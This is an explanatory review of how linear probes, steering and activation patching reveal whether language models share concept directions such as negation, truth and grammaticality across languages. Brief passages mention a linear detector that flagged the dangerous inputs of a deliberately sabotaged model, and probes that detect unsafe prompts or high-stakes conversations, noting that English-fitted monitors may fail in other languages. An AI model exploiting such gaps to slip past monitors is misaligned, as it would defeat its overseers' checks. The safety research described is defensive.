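# Linear concept probes across languages, and why causal language models can fail outside English

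## How a concept is read from a model's activations

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to the internal numbers of a neural network to test whether those numbers carry a given piece of information, such as whether a sentence contains a negation or states something true. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, dates the method's peak to between 2016 and 2019, when many studies recovered grammatical categories and similar properties from the layers of a model. Most probing research has focused on English, so *Exploring Multilingual Probing in Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) applied probes in 16 languages.

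A probe that works in English may not work in Vietnamese or Oriya. This matters for understanding how models represent meaning and for using probes as alarms. Barez and colleagues describe a linear detector that identified the dangerous inputs of a deliberately sabotaged model almost without error. A similar detector fitted on English prompts would protect a Hindi speaker only if it also worked on Hindi prompts.

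### From a sentence to activations

Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of sentences in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese for *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*. Each pair has a negated sentence, such as "We will not finish the chapter tonight," and a positive one with the same words minus the negation.

A tokeniser first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Here it probably produces eight, counting the full stop. Text in other languages is split differently. In some of the Chinese sentences, for example, the negating character and the verb merge into one token, so "not" has no token of its own.

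The model then looks up a starting vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer does two things. Its attention block moves information from one token position to another, and its feed-forward block (MLP) transforms each position on its own. Both add their result to what was already there:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

The running sum h_ℓ at one token after layer ℓ is called the activation, or hidden state. Gemma-2B, one of the smaller models that Li and colleagues probed, has 18 layers, so eight tokens produce 144 activations, each a vector of 2,048 numbers. Because each layer adds to the sum and does not overwrite it, what an early layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it.

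Three model designs matter here, and they differ in which tokens can influence an activation and in what the model learns to predict.

| Design | What feeds into a token's activation | Training task | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal (decoder-only) | The token itself and the tokens before it | Predict the next token | Llama, Qwen, Gemma |
| Encoder-only | Every token of the input | Restore masked tokens | Multilingual BERT |
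| Encoder-decoder | In the encoder, every token of the input; in the decoder, the encoder's result and the output so far | Write an output text, such as a translation | Dedicated translation systems |

German can put the negation last, as in "Wir beenden das Kapitel heute Abend nicht" ("We are not finishing the chapter tonight"). In a causal model, the activation at the verb "beenden" is identical with or without the final "nicht", because it depends only on the text up to that point. No probe at the verb can therefore distinguish the two sentences. In an encoder, the final "nicht" can influence the verb's activation.

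The training task also differs. Training penalizes a translation system for dropping a negation, because the output is then wrong. A causal model gets no such direct signal. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) attributes its ability to translate to fragments of bilingual text that happen to occur in the training data. *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (2026) notes that most of the training data for today's large models is English. Such models are usually called "English-centric", even if they can handle other languages.

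### Fitting the probe

A probe for negation needs labelled examples: activations from negated sentences (y = 1) and from their positive twins (y = 0). For each activation h it computes a score

s = w·h + b

that is, it multiplies every number in h by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant b. A score above zero counts as "negated". The weight vector w is the concept direction and b sets the threshold.

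Logistic regression is one common way to find them. It turns the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and searches for the w and b under which the true labels come out most probable. In the version that Li and colleagues used, with n examples, this means minimising

J = −(1/n) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + (λ/2n)‖w‖²

The last term penalises large weights. This matters because the probes had up to 4,096 weights but at most about 1,200 training sentences, so they could fit chance patterns in those sentences.

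The other common way needs no search. It subtracts the average activation of one class from that of the other:

w = μ₊ − μ₋

With b = −w·(μ₊ + μ₋)/2, the threshold falls halfway between the two averages. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the differences within 150 pairs per language, which gives the same direction.

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), a study of how Llama models represent true and false statements, gives a reason to prefer the difference of means to logistic regression. Suppose truth lies along one direction in the activations and another feature, such as topic, lies along a second direction that is not at right angles to it. Logistic regression tilts w away from the topic direction because this separates the training examples better, but the tilted w is a poor estimate of the truth direction. The difference of means avoids this tilt as long as both classes have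 the same mix of topics. If they don't, the difference in topic becomes part of the estimated direction. Sentence twins are useful because they keep the mix the same.

### Scoring the probe

Accuracy, the share of correct decisions, is the simplest score. Guessing between two equally large classes gives 0.5, so a result far below that suggests a problem. Li and colleagues report 0.33 for Burmese in the small model Qwen-0.5B, on roughly 300 test sentences about which city lies in which country. That is too many sentences for bad luck to explain the result. The probe probably learned a pattern from the training sentences that was reversed in the test sentences.

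Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not depend on the threshold b. It is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

A probe can still score highly on either measure by memorising. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech label, the same one wherever the word occurred, and trained the probe on those labels. Because the labels are random, the probe can only learn them by memorising words. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task. On ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe scored 97.2 on real parts of speech and 71.2 on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network used as the probe scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity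 of 4.5. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the neural network could memorise far more, which is the main argument for keeping probes linear.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word like "love" must always be a noun or always be a verb in the control task, so the task looks nothing like language and rewards pure memorisation. Later work adapts the control to whatever the probe might exploit. For example, the probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) might have learned only an activation's position in the chain of reasoning, so the paper assigns random control labels by position and measures selectivity as a difference in AUROC.

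Testing a probe across languages partly controls for memorised vocabulary, because memorising English words helps a probe little in Chinese. Memorisation still helps somewhat between languages that share names, numerals and loanwords.

### Choosing the layer and the token

A model produces over a hundred vectors per sentence, so researchers have to choose which ones to probe. According to studies reviewed in *Shared Doubt* (Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov, 2026), the layers nearest the input and the output tend to be specific to one language, so most researchers use the middle layers. Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020), in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, recovered the grammatical tree of a sentence best from layer 7 or 8 of 12. Kyriakou and colleagues let the probe learn a weighted average over all layers, and the weight was concentrated in the middle layers.

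Nguyen and colleagues searched the layers between 10 and 55 per cent of the model's depth, picked the layer and token position that worked best on English, and kept them for every other language. A researcher who instead picks the best layer for each language uses labels from that language, so the result overstates how well the probe transfers.

Probes usually read the activation of the last token, that of the concept word, or an average over all tokens. The last token is the standard choice in causal models because only its activation can draw on the whole sentence. The concept word, such as the verb under negation, is more directly tied to the concept but may come before other words needed to identify it, as in the German example. Averaging is common with encoders and requires no choice of position, but it dilutes a signal concentrated in one word.

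Small differences in which token is read can change the result. Marks and Tegmark read the activations at the full stop ending each statement. When they used the last word instead, the activations sometimes clustered mainly by that word, so statements ending in "China" were grouped together whether they were true or false. Kyriakou and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether a model's answer to a question is correct. For Qwen3 8B, with a French probe on French questions, the AUROC was 0.73 at the last token of the prompt and 0.82 at the last token of the answer. This makes sense because the model has not yet produced the answer when the prompt ends.

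### The transfer test

To test whether an English probe works in another language, a researcher fits w and b on labelled English text and freezes them. The model then processes translations of test sentences, and the frozen probe scores the resulting activations. This is called zero-shot transfer because the probe gets no labelled examples in the new language. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) uses this set-up for unsafe and safe prompts, with an English logistic probe at every layer.

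The source language does not have to be English. Kyriakou and colleagues started from French, which let them test Spanish, a close relative, and English, which dominates the training data. But the choice can affect how well a probe transfers. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) found that probes for grammatical correctness transferred better from English than from other languages in a small Llama model.

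The frozen probe's score means little alone. It needs a second probe beside it, one fitted on labelled text in the target language. On Spanish questions the French probe of Kyriakou and colleagues reached 0.82, within 0.01 of the probe fitted in Spanish. On Polish it reached 0.73 and fell 0.09 short. So a linear probe could do better on Polish than the French direction did. Elsewhere the target-language probe itself fails. In Gemma-7B, Li and colleagues fitted and tested a probe in Oriya and got an accuracy of 0.54, where English got 0.99. A poor English-to-Oriya transfer in that model would say nothing about whether the two languages share a direction, because there was hardly anything in Oriya for a linear probe to find. (Their Oriya text came from Google Translate, so some of the fault may lie with the sentences.)

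In this test, accuracy can fall to chance while AUROC stays perfect. Suppose an English probe with a threshold of zero gives three negated sentences the scores 3, 2 and 1 and three positive ones −1, −2 and −3. In Vietnamese, a language offset (the average displacement of one language's activations) could lower every score by 4. All six scores would then be below zero, so the probe would label every sentence positive and its accuracy would drop to 0.5. AUROC would stay at 1 because the probe's direction would still rank every negated sentence above every positive one, even though the threshold would be wrong for Vietnamese.

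A more direct comparison skips the test sentences and measures the angle between two directions that researchers fitted separately:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity between two probe directions is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. For a sentiment task in Qwen-1.8B, Li and colleagues found cosines above 0.6 between English and German or French in most layers, and mostly below 0.3 for Tamil, Telugu and Oriya. The low values are hard to interpret. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so 0.2 would be well above chance. But anisotropy (the crowding of activations into a narrow cone) can raise cosines between activations for reasons unrelated to the concept. Two probes fitted on different halves of the same English data would also have a cosine below 1, and papers seldom report this value, which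 gives a ceiling for comparisons between languages.

### Intervening on activations

Steering changes the activations while the model runs. The researcher picks a direction v and a strength α and replaces h with

h′ = h + αv

Nguyen and colleagues added their negation direction at one layer, to every token of a sentence that the model was translating. A positive α should turn a plain sentence into a negated one, and a negative α should do the reverse. With English sentences and Gemma-3-4B, this worked in 98 and 88 per cent of cases respectively, counting only sentences that the model translated with the right polarity without the intervention. Random directions typically produced neither change.

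Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. Marks and Tegmark prompted a model to judge the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada." They first ran the prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago" and stored every activation. Then they reran the Chicago prompt, each time swapping in one stored activation at one token and one layer, and recorded how far the model's answer moved from FALSE towards TRUE. The answer moved when they swapped activations at the city name, at the end of the statement, including its full stop, or at the last tokens of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, and this led them to probe the activations at the full stop.

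Both procedures are needed because a successful probe shows only that a classifier can recover the concept. Barez and colleagues point out that an activation can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) makes the same point about multilingual models. Marks and Tegmark compared two probes fitted on statements about cities. They used each probe's direction to try to make LLaMA-2-13B treat false statements about Spanish vocabulary as true. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model accepts the false statements as confidently as true ones, the logistic-regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference-of-means direction scored 0.77, although the two probes classified the vocabulary statements about equally well.

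The gap also runs the other way. A difference-of-means direction that they fitted on likely and unlikely text, with no true or false statements in it, scored 0.70 on the same scale, while the probes from that text did worse than chance at telling true from false on some datasets. (On the vocabulary statements truth and likelihood nearly coincide, which may explain it.)

A researcher can also delete the direction by subtracting from h its component along w, then check whether the model performs worse. A drop in performance suggests that the model used the information. Barez and colleagues warn that the absence of a drop is only weak evidence that it didn't, since the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

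### Which models, and which positions

Probing requires access to a model's activations, which companies do not provide when they offer a model only through a text interface. Outsiders can therefore probe only open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The six models in the study by Nguyen and colleagues have between 1 and 12 billion parameters. The evidence does not cover the closed frontier models of 2026, and extrapolating to them is risky because of the difference in size. Marks and Tegmark found that truth probes generalised better in larger Llama models than in the smallest one, so results from small models may understate how much larger models share across languages.

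There are four positions on the results. More than one may be correct, since one may hold for French and another for Oriya, or one for translation systems and another for chat models.

- Languages share one direction for a concept, so a probe fitted in English works elsewhere with modest losses.
- The shared space exists but has English at its centre, and the model maps other languages into it and back out again.
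- Causal models with mostly English training data lose the concept in other languages, because the differences between inputs that a probe needs collapse on the way through the layers.
- Encoders trained for translation represent concepts in a form that languages share, because their training task forces them to keep the meaning and let go of the wording.

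## The case that languages share one concept direction

A language model has limited parameters and activation dimensions, so using one direction for "plural" in French, Turkish and Hebrew is more efficient than using a separate one for each. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) make this argument about grammar in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, but it applies to any concept that several languages express.

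A rough count shows the size of the saving. Suppose the activation for concept C in language ℓ is the sum of a concept part and a language part:

h = z_C + z_ℓ

If a model combines a shared vector for each concept with a vector for each language, it needs 1,020 vectors to represent 1,000 concepts in 20 languages, compared with 20,000 if every concept has a separate vector in each language. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) draws a similar contrast for translation. If the concept part is the same in every language, the model needs one procedure per output language to turn concepts into words, or 20 in this example. If each concept is tied to its language, the model needs a procedure for every ordered pair of languages, or 380.

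The efficiency of sharing concepts may also explain why models trained mostly on English do well in other languages. More than 90 per cent of Llama 3's training text is English. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that such a model forms robust abstractions from English, then reuses them to learn other languages more efficiently. A more balanced mix of languages might even hinder sharing, if the model starts with separate abstractions for each language and never merges them. This is only a hypothesis, and training may well produce redundant representations.

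Sharing also has a drawback where languages divide things up differently. Finnish has many more grammatical cases than German, and the moon is feminine in French but masculine in German. The argument from economy should therefore be strongest for concepts such as negation or truth, which work in much the same way across languages.

### Early evidence from syntax

Chi and colleagues tested the idea in 2020 on multilingual BERT, an encoder with 110 million parameters that had seen text in 104 languages. They probed for the grammatical tree of a sentence, in which every word hangs from the word it depends on. A yes-or-no score cannot represent a tree, so they fitted a matrix B and used it to measure a distance between the activations of two words:

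d(h_i, h_j) = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

They adjusted B until this distance matched the number of steps between the two words in the tree. B therefore picks out a subspace, or set of directions, rather than the single direction an ordinary probe finds. About 64 to 128 of the 768 dimensions were enough.

They fitted such probes in 11 languages and counted the share of links in the tree that each probe placed correctly. Probes fitted in the test language averaged 76.8 per cent, and probes fitted on the other ten languages averaged 70.4 per cent. The better of two simple baselines (a BERT with random attention layers, and a chain that links each word to the next) got about 55 per cent. Fitting on the other languages therefore gave roughly 70 per cent of the improvement over the baseline that fitting in the test language gave. For Chinese, it gave only about a third.

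Similar word order alone does not explain the shared part. Chi and colleagues tested this by taking probes trained on languages that put almost all adjectives before the noun, such as German, and applying them to French, which has both orders. The probes placed French adjectives correctly 84 per cent of the time when they came before the noun and 86 per cent when they came after it.

Multilingual BERT uses context from both directions and was deliberately trained on many languages, so its shared representation of syntax across languages is only weak evidence about a causal model trained mostly on English.

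### Probes that transfer in causal models

The answer-correctness probe from Kyriakou and colleagues is a more relevant test because both of their models are causal. They fitted it on French questions and applied it to five other languages. The table gives its AUROC at the last token of the answer on MKQA, a set of factual questions human-translated into each language. The number in brackets is the difference from the AUROC of a probe fitted in the test language.

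| Test language | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.82 (−0.01) | 0.77 (−0.04) |
| English | 0.70 (−0.08) | 0.76 (−0.02) |
| Polish | 0.73 (−0.09) | 0.74 (−0.05) |
| Russian | 0.80 (+0.01) | 0.78 (−0.05) |
| Japanese | 0.64 (−0.23) | 0.77 (−0.03) |

Most of the losses are small, and a simple model can estimate how much sharing they imply. Suppose the activations for correct and incorrect answers form two round Gaussian clouds of equal width. If the best direction in a language has an AUROC of Φ(a), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then a direction at an angle θ to it has an AUROC of Φ(a cos θ). For Qwen3 8B, this gives a cosine between the French direction and each language's own direction of about 0.96 for Spanish, 0.67 for Polish and 0.32 for Japanese. These values are only rough because real activations are less regular, but even the Japanese one is far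 above the few hundredths that two random directions would give.

The poor Japanese result may also be partly noise. When Kyriakou and colleagues fitted the probe on English instead, the models' order reversed, with Qwen3 8B reaching 0.78 on Japanese and Llama 3.1 8B 0.64. Both models answered few Japanese questions correctly (12 and 14 per cent), so the probe had few positive examples to rank. The GPT-4.1 models that judged whether answers were correct also agreed less well with native speakers in Japanese than in the other languages, mostly because they rejected correct answers. On a second set of questions, Global-MMLU, the French probe scored 0.72 on Japanese in both models, at most 0.07 below a Japanese probe.

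In some cases the threshold transferred much worse than the direction. Kyriakou and colleagues also measured calibration error, the average gap between the probability the probe gives and the share of answers that are correct. For Llama 3.1 8B on Spanish, the French probe's AUROC was only 0.04 below that of a Spanish probe, but its calibration error was 0.54, compared with about 0.12 for the Spanish probe. Only 24 per cent of the Spanish answers were correct, so an error that large means the French probe was far too confident. They found that calibration suffers mainly when the model's accuracy differs between the two languages. That can't be the reason here, because the model answered almost the same share of the French questions correctly, 27 per cent. A language offset that raised all the Spanish scores would produce this pattern.

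A student project from a five-week sprint in early 2026 found an even smaller drop in performance for a concept with a direct safety use. Ivan Wiryadi translated test conversations into Indonesian and ran probes that detect high-stakes conversations on the translations, without refitting. The mean AUROC fell from 0.9046 to 0.8957 on Llama 3.1 8B at layer 12, and from 0.8972 to 0.8873 on Gemma 3 12B at layer 32. Moving from the synthetic training conversations to more natural ones lowered performance by 6 to 13 per cent, so the change of language mattered much less than the change in the kind of text.

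### The middle layers transfer best

Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) tested many more languages in *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*. They used 3,975 problems from American school mathematics competitions, each with a difficulty score between 0 and 1 based on how many people had solved it. GPT-5.1 translated the problems from English into 20 other languages. For each language and layer, they fitted a linear probe on the last token of the prompt to predict problem difficulty, then tested it on about 1,000 unseen problems in all 21 languages.

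Their score is Spearman's ρ, which is 1 if the probe ranks all the problems correctly by difficulty and 0 if its ranking is unrelated to the correct one. The table gives averages over languages. The last column shows how much a probe loses in other languages if the researcher picks the layer that works best in the probe's own language.

| Model (number of layers) | Same language: ρ, best layer | Other languages: ρ, best layer | Loss in other languages at the same-language layer |
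|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (32) | 0.822, layer 30.1 | 0.783, layer 15.7 | 0.177 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (28) | 0.805, layer 22.6 | 0.771, layer 9.1 | 0.192 |
| Llama 3.2 1B (16) | 0.797, layer 12.1 | 0.761, layer 6.1 | 0.055 |
| Qwen3 8B (36) | 0.849, layer 14.3 | 0.783, layer 8.6 | 0.114 |

The probes for Llama 3.1 8B work best near the output when tested in the language they were trained on, but about halfway through the model when tested in another language. This fits the common view that a model first builds a representation that languages share and then turns it into words of a particular language. Civelli and colleagues call the layers that transfer well "shallow", but in Llama 3.1 8B these are the middle layers. Qwen3 8B fits this view less well, since its same-language probes also peak before the halfway point.

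Late layers keep much of the shared signal. In Llama 3.1 8B, ρ falls by 0.177, from 0.783 to about 0.61. Civelli and colleagues described the transfer of late-layer probes as "poor" in their preprint and "weaker" in the version published in July 2026, and "weaker" fits the numbers better. Choosing the layer that transfers best lowers performance in the original language very little (0.014 in this model), so a developer who wants a multilingual probe has little reason to use a late layer.

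These results have two weaknesses. The cross-language scores use the best layer for each pair of languages, which inflates them, though probably only slightly, because most pairs peak at similar layers. More seriously, the probe may be detecting length and notation instead of difficulty. Numerals and formulas look the same in Turkish and Thai, and a long problem stays long in translation, so a probe that relied on these features would transfer very well without any shared concept of difficulty. Civelli and colleagues conclude that the signal is not a by-product of surface features, but they do not report how well length and notation alone predict difficulty.

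Grammaticality is a harder test, because the mistakes themselves differ between languages. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* describes a logistic probe fitted on English sentences and on damaged copies of them, with words inserted, deleted or shuffled, then tested on existing benchmarks in six other languages. On Gemma 2 9B, the probe's AUROC was 0.83 in Swedish, 0.73 in Dutch, 0.70 in Italian and Japanese, 0.67 in Chinese and 0.65 in Russian. In all six languages, it separated grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones better than the model's own sentence probabilities, which had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.66. So the English probe detected more than how unlikely a sentence is. On Llama 3.2 1B, its AUROC was only 0.57 in Japanese and Chinese. Without probes fitted in those languages for comparison, we can't tell much from the low scores about whether the direction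 is shared.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, did fit probes in the other languages. They used the difference of means and tested five causal models on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Chinese. They counted a probe as successful on a set of sentences if it was significantly more accurate, by at least 5 percentage points, than probes fitted on shuffled labels. This is a low bar, and the successful probes were only about 67 per cent accurate in English and 61 per cent in the other languages, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

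When Li and Kim replaced the local probes with English ones, the number of successes fell only a little in the two Llama models but drastically in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B. In some models, transfer failed completely between particular pairs of languages. Local probes had worked in these languages, so the models did represent grammaticality there, but in a direction that the English probe did not capture. This is direct evidence against a single shared direction in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B.

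The choice of layer may explain part of the failure, though. Li and Kim read every activation from the final layer, where Civelli and colleagues found weaker transfer. The logistic probes that transferred to six languages used the layer that worked best on English, usually a middle one. Rerunning Li and Kim's test on the middle layers of Qwen3-4B would show whether the shared direction is missing or has only weakened by the final layer.

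### Changing the activations

All the results so far come from probes. Other studies intervened on the activations to test whether a model also uses the same direction in several languages.

Brinkmann and colleagues did this with sparse autoencoders. These address the problem that a single number in an activation often responds to several unrelated things. In one small model, for example, a single one responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

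h ≈ b + f₁(h)v₁ + f₂(h)v₂ + …

The directions v₁, v₂, ... are called features. They stay fixed after training, and f₁(h) measures how strongly the first one is present in h. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but penalises using many features at once, so almost all of the f values are zero for any one token. Ideally, each feature then stands for one recognisable thing, such as a plural noun. The autoencoder learns without labels, so if the same feature responds to plurals in French and in Turkish, it does so without a researcher having marked them as the same concept.

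The team trained autoencoders on layer 16 of two causal models, Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B, the latter built for 23 languages. They also fitted a probe at this layer for each grammatical concept in each language. They estimated how much each feature contributed to a probe's decision by multiplying the change in the feature between two contrasting inputs by the probe's sensitivity to it. For every probe, they kept the 32 most influential features and compared the lists across languages.

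Depending on the concept, up to half of the most influential features were the same across languages, while the lists for different grammatical concepts shared only 14 per cent on average. One feature was among the most influential for grammatical gender in all 15 languages that mark it, even though gender seems unlikely to be represented the same way across languages. The overlap was about as large in Llama as in Aya, so it did not require a deliberately multilingual training mix.

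Brinkmann and colleagues then removed every feature that appeared in the lists of at least two languages. This cut the accuracy of the Llama probes to 61 per cent on average, which they describe as near chance. Two languages is a weak standard for "multilingual", but removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features cut accuracy almost as far, to 64 per cent. The probes therefore relied mostly on features that many languages share.

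The deletion affected what the probes could read, not what the model wrote. To test the model's output, Brinkmann and colleagues set a single shared feature to an extreme value while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the targeted property of the translation (tense, number or gender) and seldom affected the other two. The method did not work for every concept, the right strength varied by language, and the model sometimes produced nonsense. Some features that strongly influenced a probe had little effect on the translation.

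Dumas and colleagues used activation patching to find out whether a concept can be separated from its language. They gave Llama 2 7B short prompts with five examples of word translations, followed by a word to translate. One prompt asked for the German word for "book" in Italian. Another asked for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. They copied the activation of the last token from the book prompt into the lemon prompt, at one layer at a time, and looked at the model's next word:

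- When they copied at layers 0 to 11, the model still answered "lemon" in Chinese.
- At layers 12 to 16, it answered "lemon" in Italian.
- At later layers, it answered "book" in Italian.

In the middle range of layers, the copied activation changed the output language but not the concept. By that depth, the model had encoded the output language in the activation but not yet the word's meaning.

This result allows two explanations. The model may hold a concept that is independent of language, or it may hold "the German word for book" and convert it directly into Italian. To separate them, Dumas and colleagues took activations at the word for "book" in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian prompts, averaged them, and inserted the average at the word for "lemon" in the French-to-Chinese prompt. If each activation is the sum of a concept part and a language part, the average over k languages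 is

z_C + (1/k) Σ z_ℓ

If a model represents concept and language separately, averaging activations across languages should preserve the concept and blur the languages together; otherwise, the model shouldn't be able to use the average. Inserting the average led the model to answer "book" in Chinese, with a higher probability than inserting the activations from a single German prompt. The average also helped in five other models, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B.

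Chinese was one of the five languages in the average and also the language of the answer, so the Chinese word for "book" may have contributed directly to the improvement. It can't explain the whole result, because the German activations alone already produced the right Chinese word. The experiment covers translations of only about 40 single words, so it does not show that the same separation holds for a property of a whole sentence.

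Nguyen and colleagues tested negation by adding the negation direction from one language while the model translated sentences from another. A translation counted as a success if it changed polarity, stayed in the right language, avoided repetition and kept the rest of its content. Across the six models and four languages, the English direction added a negation in 48 to 100 per cent of cases and removed one in 77 to 99 per cent. In Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.5 9B, it succeeded in at least 88 per cent of cases in every language. The interventions also worked in Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, which were not used to find the directions.

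In most of these tests the model was translating into English, so the direction might only have made the word "not" more or less likely. Two findings are evidence against this. Changing the output language made almost no difference. Subtracting the direction also reversed the meaning in 68 per cent of the 44 cases where a model had translated a negated Chinese sentence without a negating word, for example with "unwilling".

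The studies also disagree about negation. Brinkmann and colleagues found little overlap between languages in the features for negation, while Nguyen and colleagues could control it in all four of their main languages with a single autoencoder feature per model. The two studies measured different things, and a list of the 32 features that most influence a probe can differ between languages even if all of them share one feature that matters for the output. The steering result is stronger evidence of what the model uses.

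Directions for figurative language should be harder to share across languages, because idioms and metaphors depend on the conventions of a language. In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) derived directions for idiom, metaphor, irony and sarcasm in six languages by subtracting the average activation of literal image captions from that of figurative sentences. They then added a direction from one language while four models continued a plain caption in another. Over 408 combinations, the share of continuations with the intended figure of speech rose from 12.1 to 20.4 per cent. It rose significantly in 233 combinations and fell significantly in 6.

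They also split each language's own direction v into two parts. One is m, the average of the directions from the other languages. The other is what remains of v after removing its component along m:

r = v − (v·m / ‖m‖²) m

The average m steered the model at least as well as the language's own direction v, while the remainder r steered it less or not at all. This suggests that the part of v that steers the model is largely shared across languages. The weakness of r is better evidence for this than the strength of m, because r would contain any representation of metaphor specific to that language. m can beat v simply because it draws on several times as many example sentences and is therefore less noisy.

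The Bengali results show why a failed intervention is hard to interpret. In Qwen3 8B, directions from other languages had no effect on the share of figurative text in Bengali (−0.6 percentage points on average). But the Bengali direction raised that share by 18.9 points when applied to other languages, so the model's Bengali activations did contain a usable direction. The model also produced figurative language in Bengali 20.8 per cent of the time when Liu and colleagues explicitly asked for it, so it had the ability, even though adding directions from other languages did not trigger it.

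### Translated tests and partial transfer

Much of this evidence comes from translated text. People translated the MKQA questions, Google Translate produced the Polish version of Global-MMLU, and GPT-5.1 translated the mathematics problems. Translations tend to follow the structure of the original and keep its names and topics, so their activations may be closer to the English ones than those of text written by a native speaker. Probes would then transfer less well in real use than in these tests. Grammaticality benchmarks partly avoid this problem because they need errors specific to the language. Scores on them are among the lowest, but that may only be because grammaticality is harder to detect.

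Bad translations could also hide a failure. The translated mathematics problems had an automatic quality score of 0.61 in Swahili and at least 0.75 in every other language. Civelli and colleagues reply that the probes would not have transferred if translation had distorted the problems. This argument is circular if the probes rely on numbers and formulas, which survive even a poor translation.

Most of the languages tested have plenty of text online. Kyriakou and colleagues tested five European languages and Japanese, and expect worse results for languages with less training data. Brinkmann and colleagues used the 23 languages that Aya's developers chose to support. The mathematics problems include some in Swahili and Telugu, but probes for other concepts transfer weakly to African languages, as a later section describes.

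Finally, transfer is usually partial. If languages shared exactly one direction, a probe trained on one language would work as well in any other as a probe trained on that other language, apart from noise. Some results come close, such as French to Spanish for answer correctness, but many do not, and some models fail on particular language pairs. At least in the middle layers, the evidence fits a shared direction plus a language-specific component better than a single direction. A probe for grammatical agreement in seventeen languages will help show how far transfer scores can settle this.

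A shared direction should also transfer about equally well both ways, because the angle between two directions is the same whichever one you measure from. But the grammaticality probes transferred better from English than from other languages. This may be because the models were trained on much more English, which gives cleaner estimates. The asymmetry would also be expected if the shared space were centred on English, as would the success of directions derived from English in steering other languages.

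## The case that the shared space is centred on English

The claim that English is at the centre of the space languages share has two versions. Some researchers think that a model given French text converts it into English words internally, processes those words and translates the result back. Others think that the middle layers hold concepts rather than words, but that these concepts lie closer to English than to any other language. Much of the evidence for both versions comes from a method that turns a middle-layer activation into words.

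### How the logit lens works

A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It borrows the last step of a causal model. After the final layer, the model normalises the activation h of the last token and multiplies it by an output matrix U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token t a score, or logit:

z_t = u_t · h

where u_t is the row for that token. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

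P(t) = e^(z_t) / Σ e^(z_s)

Activations have the same length at every layer, so a researcher can take h from layer 45 of 80 and put it through the same step. The output is the word the model would favour if the remaining 35 layers added nothing.

### From "fleur" to "flower" to "花"

The debate about English began with *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024), which applied the lens to Llama 2, a model family from 2023. Llama 2's training text was 89.7 per cent English and 0.13 per cent Chinese. One of the paper's prompts lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then gives "fleur" (flower) and leaves the translation blank. The model correctly answers "花", but in its middle layers the lens decodes the English word "flower", which appears nowhere in the prompt.

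They ran such prompts for 139 Chinese words, choosing words that are a single token in both Chinese and English so that they could read off both probabilities directly. In the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, they found three phases:

| Phase | Layers | Entropy of the lens output | Token energy | Favoured language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1–40 | About 14 bits | About 20% | None |
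| Concept | 41–70 | 1–2 bits | About 20% | English |
| Output | 71–80 | Low | Rises to 30% | Chinese |

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. It would be about 15 bits if all 32,000 tokens were equally likely, and it is close to that in the first half of the model, so the lens recovers almost nothing there. Token energy measures how closely an activation lines up with the rows of U, compared with how closely those rows line up with one another.

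The low token energy in the concept phase is a reason to doubt that the model translates into English. Most of the activation points in directions that have little to do with the next word. If the model were about to output the English word "flower", we would expect the activation to line up with the output rows about as well as it does at the end. Wendler and colleagues conclude that the model works with concepts that are "biased toward English". Their follow-up work with Dumas, in which averaged activations carried a word's meaning into another language, fits this reading.

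One of their observations fits internal translation better. When they plotted the path of the activations through the layers, it passed through a cluster of English words before reaching a cluster of Chinese ones. The middle layers therefore seem to favour English words in general, not just the English word for the right answer.

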